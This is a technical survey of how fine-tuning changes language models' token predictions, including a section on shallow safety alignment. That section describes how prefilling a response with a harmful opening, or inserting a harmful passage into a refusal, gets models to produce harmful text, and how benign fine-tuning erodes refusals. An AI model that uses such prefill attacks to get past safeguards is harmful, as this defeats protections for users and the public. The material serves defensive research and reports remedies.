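| A puzzle about the relative weights of invented objects | 390 | 15 |
| An email telling a boss that the writer is quitting | 158 | 14 |

These figures are counts, so they depend partly on the length of the response. The SFT model's list is full of words such as "Wait", "Hmm" and "Alternatively", a sign of long deliberation before the answer. Its 390 changed tokens on the puzzle would be just under 10 percent of a 4,000-token response but 39 percent of a 1,000-token one. The wording also suggests that any change of rank counts, so the lists probably include tokens that Lin and colleagues would class as marginal. Two prompts are too few to estimate a typical number. The email result is still striking,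 because a model trained only on mathematics deliberated over a routine email and had more than ten times as many changed tokens as the RL model.

Averages over whole test sets are better evidence. On 500 competition mathematics problems, KL divergence from the base model was 0.372 for the SFT model without thinking and 0.084 for the RL model. On IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions about format and length, the values were 0.283 and 0.019. The SFT model's divergence was about four times the RL model's on mathematics and about fifteen times on IFEval, a kind of task that neither model had trained on. The mean change in rank was 10.6 for the SFT model and 0.98 for the RL model, although a few extreme tokens could account for much of the SFT figure.

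SFT changed more tokens than RL, and the SFT models also got worse at other tasks. The base model averaged 45.7 on four tests that need little reasoning, including conversational questions and instruction following. The SFT model without thinking fell to 29.0 and the one with thinking to 21.1, while the RL model rose to 53.2. A correlation across three models can't show that the extra changed tokens caused the loss, but it makes it unlikely that all of SFT's changes were harmless differences in phrasing.

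### Why training on a model's own answers changes less

The usual explanation is the source of the training text. RLVR is on-policy, so the model trains on responses it has just produced, whereas the responses in SFT normally come from people or another model. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) argues that, among the ways of solving a new task, on-policy training favours those closest to the starting model in KL divergence. SFT moves the model towards its training examples, which may be arbitrarily far from the starting model.

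A simplified case makes the argument concrete. Let $Q$ be the base model's distribution over whole responses to one problem, and let $q$ be the probability that a response drawn from it is correct. Discard the incorrect responses and rescale the rest, so that $Q^*(y)=Q(y)/q$ for every correct response $y$. For any model $P$ that always answers correctly,

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q^*)+\ln\frac{1}{q}$$

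This follows from replacing $Q(y)$ with $q\,Q^*(y)$ inside the logarithm. The last term is the minimum KL from the base model for any model that always answers correctly. If the base model solves the problem one time in four, this minimum is $\ln 4$, or 1.39 nats, for the entire response, whether it has 50 tokens or 5,000. KL adds up over tokens, so a model can go from 25 percent to 100 percent correct while differing from the base model by 0.5 nats or more at fewer than three tokens per response, on average.

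The other term measures how far $P$'s correct answers differ from those the base model would have written itself, including in wording, layout and length. This term is zero for $Q^*$, which is the target when training uses the base model's own successful attempts. If training uses another model's solutions instead, the target also includes that model's style. If those differences in style add 0.1 nats per token, they add 50 nats over a 500-token solution, on top of the unavoidable 1.39.

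Real training changes the model by more than this minimum. If the KL of 0.084 that Huan and colleagues report for their RL model is an average per token, it comes to about 42 nats over 500 tokens, whereas the minimum is 0.69 nats for a problem that the base model solves half the time. RL on mathematics therefore changes much more than correctness requires. The argument is also of little use when $q$ is close to zero, because a model that almost never writes a correct response has few successes to learn from. Training on a teacher's text may then be the only option, and it may change the model a lot.

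The DAPO result fits the explanation. DAPO does not penalise drift from the base model, yet more than 83 percent of positions had near-zero divergence. If the penalty were the only thing keeping RLVR close to the base model, most positions should have changed. Small learning rates and capped updates could still help keep it close, and SFT runs usually have no cap on updates.

The same reasoning implies that the source of the training text matters more than whether the method is called SFT or RLHF. SFT on the base model's own correct answers also has $Q^*$ as its target and should change few tokens. RLHF also trains on the model's own responses, but it rewards what people prefer, which may well include a new tone at many points in an answer. That could be why Llama 2-Chat is no closer to its base model than the SFT-only models are to theirs.

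### Comparing the counts

The table below collects the results. AIME refers to the 2024 competition problems, and "own" means the tuned model wrote the text used to compare the two models.

| Study | Models | Training | Text scored | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Llama 2 7B, Llama 2-Chat | SFT and RLHF | own, 1,000 prompts | base rank | 77.7% unshifted, 14.5% marginal, 7.8% shifted |
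| Lin and colleagues | Llama 2 7B and Vicuna; Mistral 7B and Mistral-Instruct | SFT | own, 1,000 prompts | base rank | 5–7% shifted |
| Ghosh and colleagues | Llama 2, several sizes | SFT with LoRA or full fine-tuning | own, 800 prompts | average KL, base probability and base rank | small change with LoRA, much larger with full fine-tuning |
| *The Imitation Game* | assistants of 4 to 8 billion parameters | further SFT | own, reasoning and mathematics | base rank | 78.9% unshifted, 15.6% marginal, 5.5% shifted |
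| *The Imitation Game* | the same | GRPO | own, reasoning and mathematics | base rank | 95.1% unshifted, 4.8% marginal, 0.2% shifted |
| *Sparse but Critical* | Qwen2.5-32B | RLVR | own, AIME | JS, truncated distributions | near zero at over 83% (DAPO) and over 98% (SimpleRL) |
| *Sparse but Critical* | Qwen2.5-32B | SFT on DeepSeek-R1 responses | own, AIME | JS, truncated distributions | more high-divergence positions than DAPO |
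| Huan and colleagues | Qwen3-14B-Base | SFT on Qwen3-32B responses | own, two prompts | tokens with a changed rank | 390 and 158 |
| Huan and colleagues | Qwen3-14B-Base | RL with checked answers | own, two prompts | tokens with a changed rank | 15 and 14 |

Lin and colleagues describe the change from SFT as confined to a very small fraction of tokens, while Meng and colleagues describe it as dense and spread over the whole response. Much of the apparent conflict comes from what each compares SFT with. In *The Imitation Game*, SFT left nearly four fifths of first choices unchanged and shifted 5.5 percent of all tokens. That is a small share of the total, but more than twenty times the 0.2 percent that GRPO shifted.

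Another part of the difference between the published percentages comes from how change is measured. When SFT makes the base model's own first choice more certain, JS divergence rises but the base rank stays at 1. Such sharpening appears to be common. Meng and colleagues found that at high-divergence positions, the SFT model often spread its probability over far fewer candidates than the base model did. The same SFT model could therefore seem to change few tokens when measured by base rank and many when measured by JS divergence. The published percentages come from different models, so nobody can work out from them how large this effect is.

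The training text also differs. Vicuna and Mistral-Instruct learned to chat, and a base model has already seen plenty of explanatory prose that resembles chat answers. The SFT models of Meng and colleagues learned to imitate long reasoning traces with expressions of doubt, backtracking and restarts, which were probably much rarer in pretraining. Longer responses also raise the raw count of changed tokens, though length alone does not raise the percentage.

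Still, long traces can't be the whole explanation, because Huan and colleagues trained the SFT model with the KL of 0.372 without thinking traces. Training on another model's text doesn't always produce a broad change either. Ghosh and colleagues used Alpaca, 52,000 examples generated with an OpenAI model, as one of their datasets, and their LoRA models stayed close to the base model. The number of changed tokens probably depends on how improbable the training responses are under the base model and how strongly the training pushes the model towards them. If so, a teacher whose style is close to the base model's, a low learning rate or a restricted method such as LoRA would each keep that number down.

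A direct test would train one base model on one set of problems in three ways: SFT on a teacher's correct solutions, SFT on the base model's own correct solutions, and RLVR. The three runs would need comparable learning rates, and the researchers would report base rank and KL for each model. If the source of the text explains the difference between SFT and RLVR, the model trained on its own solutions should resemble the RLVR model. If it resembles the model trained on the teacher's solutions instead, the difference comes from the training method itself, and the explanation in *RL's Razor* would need revision.

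## Which tokens change and where in the response they fall

Lin and colleagues examined which tokens shifted as well as how many, because a count alone does not distinguish a comma from the "cannot" that turns an answer into a refusal. They report that fine-tuning mostly changes words that set the tone and structure of a response, and that changes are most common near the beginning.

### Kinds of shifted token

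Their examples of frequently shifted tokens fall into a few groups. The words in brackets are typical continuations.

| Kind | Shifted tokens | Effect on the response |
|---|---|---|
| Greetings and courtesies | "Thank" (you for reaching out), "Hello", "Of" (course), "Great" (question), "glad" | opens with a polite reply to the user |
| List openers | "Here" (are some), "including" (:), "1" (.) | leads into a list of items |
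| Connectives and disclaimers | "However", "Instead", "must point" (out) | adds a qualification or warning |
| Refusals and apologies | "sorry", "apolog", "cannot" | declines all or part of the request |
| Closing reminders | "Rem" | begins "Remember" and a final summary |

"However", "cannot", "Here" and "To" shifted often across the three pairs of base and tuned models. "Apolog" and "Rem" are fragments because the models' tokenizers split the longer words. Tuned models also tend to invite further questions. The tuned models in two of the pairs had only supervised fine-tuning, so a model can learn these word choices without reinforcement learning.

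Most of the words that convey the answer fell at unshifted positions. For example, in the response that names the Chihuahua, most of the words about the breed's weight and length also ranked first in the base model.

This evidence rests on lists of the most frequent shifted tokens, which favour words that recur. Suppose 500 shifts fall on "However" and another 500 fall on 500 different nouns. "However" would top the list and none of the nouns would appear, although half of the shifts were on content words. The lists therefore show that stylistic words often shift, but not what share of all shifted tokens is stylistic. Measuring that share would require classifying every shifted token or a random sample of them.

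The kinds of token that change also depend on the training text. After SFT on mathematics, Huan and colleagues found changes in "Wait" and "Hmm", which express doubt rather than courtesy.

### The same word in different contexts

*Sparse but Critical* sorts words the same way for a model trained with RLVR on mathematics. The model often wrote common function words, words about reasoning and some pieces of equations at positions with high JS divergence, and mostly wrote numerals, operators and other parts of mathematical expressions at positions with low divergence.

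"The" is among the most frequent words at high-divergence positions, but Meng and colleagues found low divergence at the great majority of its occurrences. It appears so often at high-divergence positions because it is so common overall. For example, if "the" occurred 4,000 times in a sample and 5 percent of those occurrences had high divergence, it would account for 200 high-divergence positions. If "Wait" occurred 50 times and 80 percent of those occurrences had high divergence, it would account for 40. "The" would be five times as frequent at these positions, although any given "Wait" would be far more likely to have high divergence.

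A token's importance depends on what else the model could have written at that point. After "at the end of", the base and fine-tuned models will probably both write "the". At the start of a sentence, the fine-tuned model may write "the" where the base model would have written an equation, and the solution then takes a different course. A list of stylistic words cannot separate these two cases because the word is the same in both.

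The base model's uncertainty may predict which tokens change better than the words themselves do. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, and it is zero when the model is certain. Meng and colleagues found mostly low entropy at positions that training did not change. Their SFT model diverged from the base model mainly where the base model's entropy was high. They caution that the SFT model's responses may be unusual text for the base model, which would raise its entropy there. The RLVR model trained with DAPO also changed some of the base model's low-entropy predictions.

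These results complicate the contrast between style and content. A numeral after an equals sign is often predictable because earlier words determine which calculation to do. Likewise, "However" at the start of a sentence makes an objection likely, and the base model may then predict the objection correctly. But if the base model would have started the sentence with "Therefore", it could have gone on to make the opposite claim. The factual words in the objection would count as unshifted even though they followed from a shifted connective.

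### How much depends on a stylistic token

Banning a small stylistic device can make a tuned model's answers much less comprehensive. *One Token Away from Collapse* (2026) imposes eight kinds of lexical constraint, such as a ban on a punctuation mark, and uses GPT-4o to compare the constrained answers with ordinary ones. Comprehensiveness fell by 14.2 percent for a Mistral model, 23.4 percent for a Llama model and 39.9 percent for a Qwen model. GPT-4o rated the ordinary answer better in 77 to 98 percent of the comparisons. The decline was larger for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model than for an 8-billion-parameter one.

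The loss when commas are banned suggests that punctuation helps these models produce long, well-organised answers, because commas carry no facts and should be easy to replace if they are purely decorative. The ban may also cue the models to write short, simple text. These results are for tuned models, so they don't by themselves show that fine-tuning created the dependence on punctuation.

A style that appears in a tuned model is also not necessarily a product of tuning. *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (Mahapatra, 2026) examined 17 models with 24 probes, each counting a feature such as semicolons, bullet points or the phrase "delve into". For each of the 13 models in the main analysis, it divided each feature's frequency in 1,000 generated texts by its frequency in a large corpus of human writing. On average, numbered lists were about 19 times as frequent as in the corpus, "in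 conclusion" about 50 times and headings about 169 times. Semicolons appeared at 3 percent of their frequency in the corpus. The highest figure for "delve into", 178 times the human rate, came from the base version of Llama 3.1 8B.

Mahapatra concludes that fine-tuning neither creates nor worsens this narrow style, because the four pairs of base and tuned models did not differ significantly, but the data are too weak to support that conclusion. The average ratio rose in three pairs, from 2.9 to 7.0 for Mistral, from 4.0 to 10.9 for Llama 3.2 3B and from 8.1 to 104.6 for OLMo, and fell slightly in the other. With so few features and such extreme values, a test can easily miss a large effect. If the OLMo average weights all 24 features equally, headings account for more than four fifths of it, because they hardly ever occur in that model's corpus. The Mistral pair also compares version 0.3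 of the base model with version 0.2 of the tuned one.

All fifteen of his prompts ask for an essay on a topic such as remote work or climate change, and no model began a sentence with "Certainly" or "Absolutely". The study therefore provides little evidence about the greetings and refusals that Lin and colleagues found. It shows that base models can overproduce essay-like features when the prompt asks for an essay. When a tuned model uses those features, its style may be recognisable as a chatbot's even though all the positions where they appear count as unshifted.

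Mahapatra also proposes that some features reinforce themselves. A heading or a numbered item makes another one likely, so a model that has started a structured answer tends to keep that structure. He acknowledges that he has not tested this causally. If he is right, fine-tuning may need to change only the "1" that opens a list, and the base model would then produce "2" and "3".

### The start, the middle and the end

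Lin and colleagues averaged three measures over their 1,000 prompts at each token position. KL divergence fell as the response went on. The base model's probability for the chosen token rose and came close to 1 in the last positions. The average base rank dropped below 5 soon after the fifth token.

Some of this fall may occur because short responses drop out of the average at later positions. A 40-token refusal counts toward the average at token 10 but not at token 300. If refusals differ more from the base model's predictions than long answers do, the average would fall as refusals dropped out, even if divergence stayed constant within each response.

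Meng and colleagues avoid this by dividing each token's position by the length of its response. For both of their main RLVR models, divergence was highest near the start, fell through the middle and rose modestly towards the end. They link the early peak to choosing an overall approach, and the late rise to formatting the answer and deciding to stop. Lin and colleagues average by token number, which would mostly hide a late rise, although the closing reminders they report would be consistent with one.

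These are averages, and individual responses vary widely. Meng and colleagues found isolated points of high divergence throughout responses, so the models can still differ sharply in the middle of one. Their SFT model diverged more than their DAPO model throughout, but its divergence also peaked near the start. Divergence is therefore concentrated early under both kinds of training, while whether the models nearly agree in the middle depends much more on the method and the training text.

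### How the opening shapes later agreement

The training loss may affect early tokens more, but even if it didn't, the difference between the two models would shrink somewhat over the response because both predict from the same preceding text. Once that text includes the tuned model's "Thank you for asking! Here are some", a helpful list is very likely to follow, so the base model predicts one too.

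A simple model shows how far this can go. Suppose the base model's distribution over whole responses, $Q$, mixes assistant-like responses, $P$, with everything else it might write, $R$:

$$Q=wP+(1-w)R$$

Suppose also that fine-tuning only selects $P$. With $w=0.02$, the odds that the base model is continuing an assistant-like response start at 1 to 49. If each token of the response is twice as probable under $P$ as under $R$, these odds double with every token. The probability is about 40 percent after five tokens and about 95 percent after ten. By then the base model's predictions nearly match the tuned model's, although the base model's weights have not changed.

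The total divergence also has a limit. Since $Q(y)$ is never less than $wP(y)$,

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)\le\ln\frac{1}{w}$$

For $w=0.02$ this is 3.9 nats for the entire response, regardless of its length. A 400-token response would therefore average less than 0.01 nats per token. If tuning only selected a kind of text that the base model could already write, we would expect the per-token value to be high at the start of the response and low for the long remainder.

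Meng and colleagues' SFT model does not fit this picture well, because its divergence stays elevated to the end of the response. At an average of 0.05 nats per token, the total would reach the 3.9 nats in fewer than 80 tokens, and their model wrote long solutions. The comparison is rough because they measured JS rather than KL divergence, but it suggests that this model learned to write in a way that the base model does not fully adopt after reading the opening.

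Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, studied how an opening narrows a model's own later choices. They use the branching factor, which is the effective number of plausible next tokens per step. If $H$ is the total entropy of a response of $N$ tokens, the branching factor is

$$B=e^{H/N}$$

A model that always chose evenly among four tokens would have a branching factor of 4. Yang and colleagues sampled 50 responses per prompt from Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, on tasks ranging from multiple-choice questions to stories. The tuned models' branching factors were between a fifth and a half of their base models'. The gap could be much larger at the start of a response, with 12 plausible tokens for the base model and 1.2 for the tuned one. If those values held for five tokens, the base model would have about 250,000 plausible openings and the tuned model would have two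 or three.

The branching factor usually fell as a response went on, in both base and tuned models. To find out why, Yang and colleagues replaced part of the preceding text and measured the effect. They conclude that the decline is largely a general effect of a model conditioning on its own output, and that fine-tuning sets the branching factor's level and how steeply it falls. Unexpected text could raise the branching factor again.

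Two models that both become more certain in the same context are more likely to agree, so some of the fall in divergence across positions would probably appear for any two competent models that read the same text. But the branching factor describes one model at a time. If two models are each certain of a different token, both branching factors are close to 1 and the divergence is at its largest.

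Yang and colleagues also gave base models a short opening in the style of a tuned model, and the branching factor dropped quickly. They propose that tuning steers a model towards words such as "Sure", which lead to predictable continuations that the base model could already produce. The experiment supports the claim about what follows these words better than the claim that tuning steers the model towards them. Even so, the base model's narrower set of continuations may differ from the tuned model's.

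### Refusals

Refusals show most clearly how fine-tuning changes the opening of a response, because the first few words determine whether the rest helps with a harmful request. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) tested models on 330 harmful requests. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1 percent of its responses with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and a tuned version of Google's Gemma 7B began 96.7 percent with "I am unable".

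Qi and colleagues gave base models the start of a response, let them finish it and had GPT-4 judge the result. The base models needed little more than those opening words.

| Opening supplied | Harmful responses, Llama 2 7B base | Harmful responses, Gemma 7B base |
|---|---|---|
| none | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

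Pretraining text contains many refusals, and people who write "I cannot" seldom go on to do the thing. Base models have learned this pattern, so fine-tuning can make a model look safe by raising the probability of a few opening words. Qi and colleagues call the result shallow safety alignment. If $h$ is a harmful response to the request $x$, its probability is

$$p(h\mid x)=p(h_1\mid x)\;p(h_2,\dots,h_n\mid x,h_1)$$

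Training can make this product tiny by reducing only the first factor. The second factor, which describes what the model does once a harmful response has begun, may stay as high as in the base model.

Qi and colleagues compared tuned and base models' predictions on harmful answers written by a third model. For both the Llama and the Gemma pair, KL divergence was much higher in the first few tokens than later. This decline has a different cause from the one in the mixture example, where the base model's predictions catch up with those of a polite assistant. The tuned model would almost never write these harmful answers, but after a few tokens of one, its predictions return towards the base model's. Its safety therefore depends heavily on how the response begins.

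Qi and colleagues say that most of the KL "budget" in tuning goes to the opening. That is a fair description of these texts, but not of the models' responses in general, because the tuned model did not write these texts. The KL might be distributed differently across the model's own refusals.

They attribute the problem to the content of the training examples. People who write SFT examples put the refusal at the start and have no reason to begin a harmful answer and then break off. RLHF scores the model's own responses. Once nearly all of these open with a refusal, training almost never corrects the later part of a harmful answer.

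### Making refusals deeper

Qi and colleagues tested a remedy that supplies the missing cases. They built 256 training examples, each with a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. During training, the refusal came immediately half the time and after 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer the other half. Only the refusal counted in the loss. A response that switches from a harmful answer to a refusal is incoherent, so annotators would be unlikely to write one. To preserve the model's ordinary behaviour, they mixed in harmless instructions paired with its own earlier answers.

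After this further SFT, Llama-2-7B-Chat diverged much more from its base model at the later tokens of harmful answers. It also returned to a refusal far more often after a harmful start. Its win rate against an older OpenAI model on general instructions fell from 51.8 to 49.5 percent. Shallow refusals are therefore not an unavoidable result of SFT, since SFT on different examples made them deeper.

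A related problem arises when a developer fine-tunes an assistant again for a narrow task, because even harmless data can weaken its refusals. If refusals depend on the opening, protecting the opening should preserve them. Qi and colleagues tested this with a loss that limits how far the new model can move from the original at each position. It multiplies the usual gradient, the signal that adjusts the weights, by

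$$w_t=\frac{2}{1+e^{\beta_t d_t}}$$

where $d_t$ is the increase in the log-probability of the training token since fine-tuning began. At the start $d_t$ is 0 and the factor is 1, as in ordinary SFT. Once the log-probability has risen by 1 nat, the factor is 0.24 if $\beta_t$ is 2 but 0.95 if $\beta_t$ is 0.1. They set $\beta_t$ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for all the others, so training slows down mainly in the opening.

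Ordinary SFT on dialogue summaries raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's share of harmful responses from 1.5 to 23.4 percent. With the constraint, the share rose only to 3.2 percent, and summary quality was almost the same (50.1 against 51.7). Results for database queries were similar. On school mathematics, ordinary SFT caused little harm, so the constraint prevented less, and accuracy was 37.4 percent with the constraint and 41.7 without it. The Gemma model's refusals barely weakened on any of the three tasks, so there was almost no harm for the constraint to prevent. The Llama results are good evidence that the opening of a response matters causally, since limiting change at five positions preserved most of the refusals.

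Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, protect particular tokens at every position instead of every token at the first five positions. To choose the tokens, they had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answer harmful requests safely and compared its next-token probabilities with those of its base model. They averaged the difference for each token over all positions and kept the 50 tokens with the largest increase. The top ten are "I", "'m", the comma, "or", "Such", "provide", "can", "cannot", "but" and "assistant". Only "cannot" expresses a refusal by itself. The others are ordinary tokens that help form refusals, and "can" would be just as useful in a sentence that agrees to help.

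They also changed the scores of these 50 tokens directly while Qwen2.5-7B was writing. Raising the scores cut the share of harmful responses from 33.5 to 0.5 percent, while raising the scores of random tokens left it at 35.0 percent. Blocking the 50 tokens increased the share only to 41.5 percent. These tokens are enough to produce refusals, but the model can also avoid harmful answers without them. The comparison with random tokens is weaker than it looks, because the boost multiplied a token's odds by about 148, which has little effect on a random token that had almost no chance of being chosen.

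During later fine-tuning, Wang and colleagues penalise the model for moving away from the original model's probabilities on these tokens. The penalty depends on context, because the original model assigns "can" a different probability in a recipe than in a refusal. In tests with four model families and training data that was up to 10 percent harmful, 5.75 to 9.27 percent of responses were harmful on one benchmark and 13.5 to 29.5 percent on another. Accuracy on the new tasks stayed close to that of ordinary fine-tuning. Protecting a short list of words therefore keeps much of the safety training, although a substantial share of responses on the second benchmark were still harmful.

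Preference training can change later tokens in a response than SFT on refusals can, because its examples include complete unsafe answers. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) used DPO with LoRA on three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters whose built-in refusals had been removed. Their three-stage curriculum starts with pairs in which the model's own answer already resembles the safe response and moves on to harder ones. Each later stage uses the model from the previous stage as its reference model.

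The suppression of a token in an unsafe response is the drop in its log-probability from the untrained to the trained model. At positions 20 to 100, mean suppression across the three models was 3.3 with standard DPO and 9.0 with the curriculum. In natural logarithms, this means a typical token became about 27 times less probable with standard DPO and about 8,100 times less probable with the curriculum. Even standard DPO suppressed tokens well beyond the opening, as expected from a loss that lowers the probability of the whole unsafe response.

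Greater suppression does not necessarily mean better refusals. Standard DPO keeps the model near one fixed reference point, whereas the curriculum moves that point twice, which lets the model change more. Measuring suppression also does not show what the model writes instead. The behavioural results are more convincing. On three safety benchmarks unlike the training data, the average share of harmful responses was 23.5 percent with standard DPO and 9.9 percent with the curriculum, and the models still almost never refused harmless requests. An earlier curriculum with the same moving reference point, but with random order inside each stage, left more harmful responses on every benchmark, so the moving reference point cannot explain the whole improvement.

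## Why the training loss moves some tokens more than others

The SFT loss gives every response token the same weight, but the size of the adjustment at each position depends on how poorly the model predicted the token in the training example. Tokens that the base model already expects therefore contribute very little to the update, which partly explains why researchers find that few tokens change after training.

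### The gradient at one token

A model first computes a raw score, or logit, $z_i$ for every token $i$ in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

If the token in the training example is $y$, the loss at that position is $-\ln p_y=-z_y+\ln\sum_k e^{z_k}$. Its derivative with respect to each logit is

$$\frac{\partial(-\ln p_y)}{\partial z_i}=p_i-\mathbf{1}[i=y]$$

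where the last term is 1 for the target token $y$ and 0 for every other token. The gradient is the predicted probabilities minus a one at the target. Training moves against the gradient, so it pushes the target's logit up in proportion to $1-p_y$ and every other logit down in proportion to that token's own probability.

Suppose a response has 100 tokens, and the base model gives 90 of them a probability of 0.98 each and the other 10 a probability of 0.05 each.

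| | 90 expected tokens | 10 unexpected tokens | Share from the 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss per token | 0.02 | 3.00 | |
| Total loss | 1.8 | 30.0 | 94% |
| Gradient on the target logit, per token (absolute value) | 0.02 | 0.95 | |
| Summed gradient on the target logits | 1.8 | 9.5 | 84% |

The gradient is less concentrated in a few tokens than the loss is, because a token's gradient on the target logit cannot exceed 1 in size, whereas its loss has no upper limit. A token with probability 0.0005 has a loss of 7.6, compared with 3.0 for a token with probability 0.05, but its gradient is only slightly larger. In the earlier "Canberra" example, the closing marker accounts for 54 percent of the loss and 32 percent of the summed gradient.

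A token at 0.6 is the base model's first choice, yet its gradient is still 0.4. SFT therefore sharpens many predictions without overturning them.

The formula contradicts the claim by Shen and colleagues that easy tokens take up most of the training signal, at least if "easy" means well predicted. It would take 475 tokens, each predicted with probability 0.98, to match the summed gradient of the ten unexpected tokens above. Their claim is more plausible for tokens that are common but not yet well predicted, such as the list markers of a new style early in training.

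### Gradients that cancel

A large gradient at one position doesn't always lead to a lasting change, because other examples may push the other way. If a share $r_i$ of the training responses continue a given context with token $i$, the average gradient on that token's logit is

$$p_i-r_i$$

Suppose the base model gives "large" and "big" a probability of 0.5 each, and the training responses use each word half the time. Every example produces a gradient of 0.5 on its target, but these gradients cancel on average. If the base model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.02 and every response opens with it, the gradients all point in the same direction.

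Gradients accumulate where the training responses consistently differ from the base model's predictions. If the base model is trained on its own random samples, many of the sampled tokens have low probability, but the average gradient is zero in every context because the model already gives each token a probability that matches how often it occurs. Greetings and closing markers, however, recur in almost every fine-tuning example, and the base model underestimates their probability each time. This is probably one reason they change so readily, while a rare noun that is equally improbable may not.

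Real contexts are rarely identical, so the cancellation is only approximate. It also requires many varied examples. A model trained for several passes over 1,000 examples, as LIMA was, can start to learn the exact wording of each one.

### Autoregressive consistency

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses the small gradient of well-predicted tokens to explain why safety training mainly changes the opening of a response. Once a refusal has begun with "I cannot", the base model can already predict much of the rest, so the later tokens give little gradient and most of the training signal comes from the opening.

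They define autoregressive consistency to mean that, for any small $\varepsilon$, the base model gives each next token of the response a probability above $1-\varepsilon$ after some position $t_c$. They assume that this holds for harmful requests paired with either a refusal or a harmful answer.

The proof starts from the softmax function. When one token has a probability close to 1, changing the logits slightly barely alters the probabilities. If $C$ limits how fast the logits can change with the weights, the gradient from a single late token satisfies

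$$\left\|\nabla_\theta\big(-\ln p_\theta(y_{t+1}\mid x,y_{1:t})\big)\right\|<\frac{C\sqrt{2\varepsilon}}{1-\varepsilon},\qquad t>t_c$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $y_{1:t}$ for the first $t$ tokens of the response. The same fact limits how much an update can disturb the late predictions, even if the update comes from the opening tokens. After each training step the late tokens are still nearly certain, with a slightly larger $\varepsilon$:

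$$\varepsilon_{k+1}=\varepsilon_k+C\sqrt{2\varepsilon_k}\,\eta\|\nabla L\|+\frac{B}{2}\eta^2\|\nabla L\|^2$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\nabla L$ is the gradient of the whole loss, and $B$ limits the curvature of the predictions. Repeating the argument for every step shows that the tuned model's late predictions stay within a chosen distance of the base model's. Lyu and colleagues prove this for both SFT and DPO.

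The theorem's conditions are demanding. The permitted learning rate shrinks as the number of steps grows, so the theorem covers only training that moves the weights a short total distance. The proof also assumes that training succeeds on the opening tokens. Any finite response meets the definition if $t_c$ is its last position, so the result is informative only when $t_c$ comes early.

The theorem's bound is also looser than necessary. The logit gradient derived above has length at most $\sqrt2\,(1-p_y)$, so a late token contributes at most $C\sqrt2\,\varepsilon$. For $\varepsilon=0.02$ this is about $0.03C$, whereas the theorem's bound is about $0.20C$. In a 100-token refusal with five opening tokens, the opening can contribute at most about $7C$. The theorem's bound allows the other 95 tokens to contribute up to $19C$ in total, while the tighter bound limits them to $2.7C$, which makes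 the explanation more convincing than the published proof does.

To test their assumption, Lyu and colleagues took 256 harmful instructions from Qi and colleagues' dataset, each with a refusal and a harmful answer. They measured the average probability that the Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B base models gave to each next token. This probability rose sharply after the first few positions and then levelled off, for both refusals and harmful answers. But they say that probabilities around 0.5 are already high for open-ended text, and they present the result as support for a softer version of the assumption.

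How much of the gradient comes from a response's opening depends heavily on whether the later tokens have an average probability of 0.5 or 0.98. At 0.5, the theorem's bound is $2C$, which is more than any token can contribute, so it rules nothing out. For example, the first five tokens of a 50-token refusal might have an average probability of 0.1. If the other 45 average 0.98, the first five supply 83 percent of the summed gradient on the target logits. If the other 45 average 0.5, the first five supply only 17 percent, although each still gets a larger gradient than a typical later token.

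The explanation could still hold if gradients from different refusals cancel. When the base model gives a token a probability of 0.5, the alternatives are often phrases that mean the same thing, and the training refusals may use those phrases in similar proportions. Averaging the gradient at each position over many refusals would show how much cancels.

In another experiment, Lyu and colleagues inserted a short harmful passage partway through a refusal. Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9B-it then produced harmful text in more than 75 percent of cases. This is good evidence that models tend to continue a passage once it has begun, even after safety training, but it doesn't show which response tokens the training gradient comes from.

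### How one update changes other predictions

So far the calculation has treated each position mostly on its own, although all positions share the same weights. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, describe how one small training step changes predictions elsewhere as a product of three matrices:

$$\Delta\ln\pi(\cdot\mid x_o)\approx-\eta\,A(x_o)\,K(x_o,x_u)\,G(x_u,y_u)$$

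The formula gives the change in the model's log-probabilities for an input $x_o$ when it trains on another input $x_u$ with target $y_u$. $G$ is the logit gradient derived above. $K$ measures how similarly the logits for the two inputs depend on the weights, and $A$ converts changes in logits into changes in log-probabilities. For a whole response, each input includes the preceding response tokens, and the right-hand side becomes a sum over all the training tokens.

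One example is a network that recognises handwritten digits. Training it on a picture of a 4 also makes it slightly more likely to label a picture of a 9 as a 4, because the two look alike. The training hardly changes its predictions for digits that look different from a 4.

The language-model experiments used Pythia models of 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters and two small Qwen1.5 models, all fine-tuned on 5,000 prompts with preferred responses. Every 25 updates, the experiments measured the log-probability of several kinds of response to 500 of the training prompts. The models had not trained on most of these responses.

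| Response scored after a training prompt | Log-probability during SFT |
|---|---|
| its own training response | rises throughout |
| the training response to a different prompt | rises throughout, more slowly |
| a rephrasing, a less preferred response, a response from the test set or a random English sentence | rises slightly, then falls |
| the training response with its words shuffled, or random words | falls throughout |

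Early in training, the gradient is large, and training raises the probability of both the training response and similar texts. As the model fits the training response, the gradient and this side effect shrink. The probabilities of all possible responses must sum to one, so the alternatives start to lose probability. This suggests that extra passes over the data can turn a general shift in style into a preference for particular wording.

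SFT keeps raising the probability that a model will answer one prompt with the training response to another, because the model trains on that response directly, although after a different prompt. Ren and Sutherland propose that this is how SFT increases some hallucinations, since a model may answer one question with phrases or facts from the answer to another. They measured whole responses, so their results don't show which tokens account for the change.

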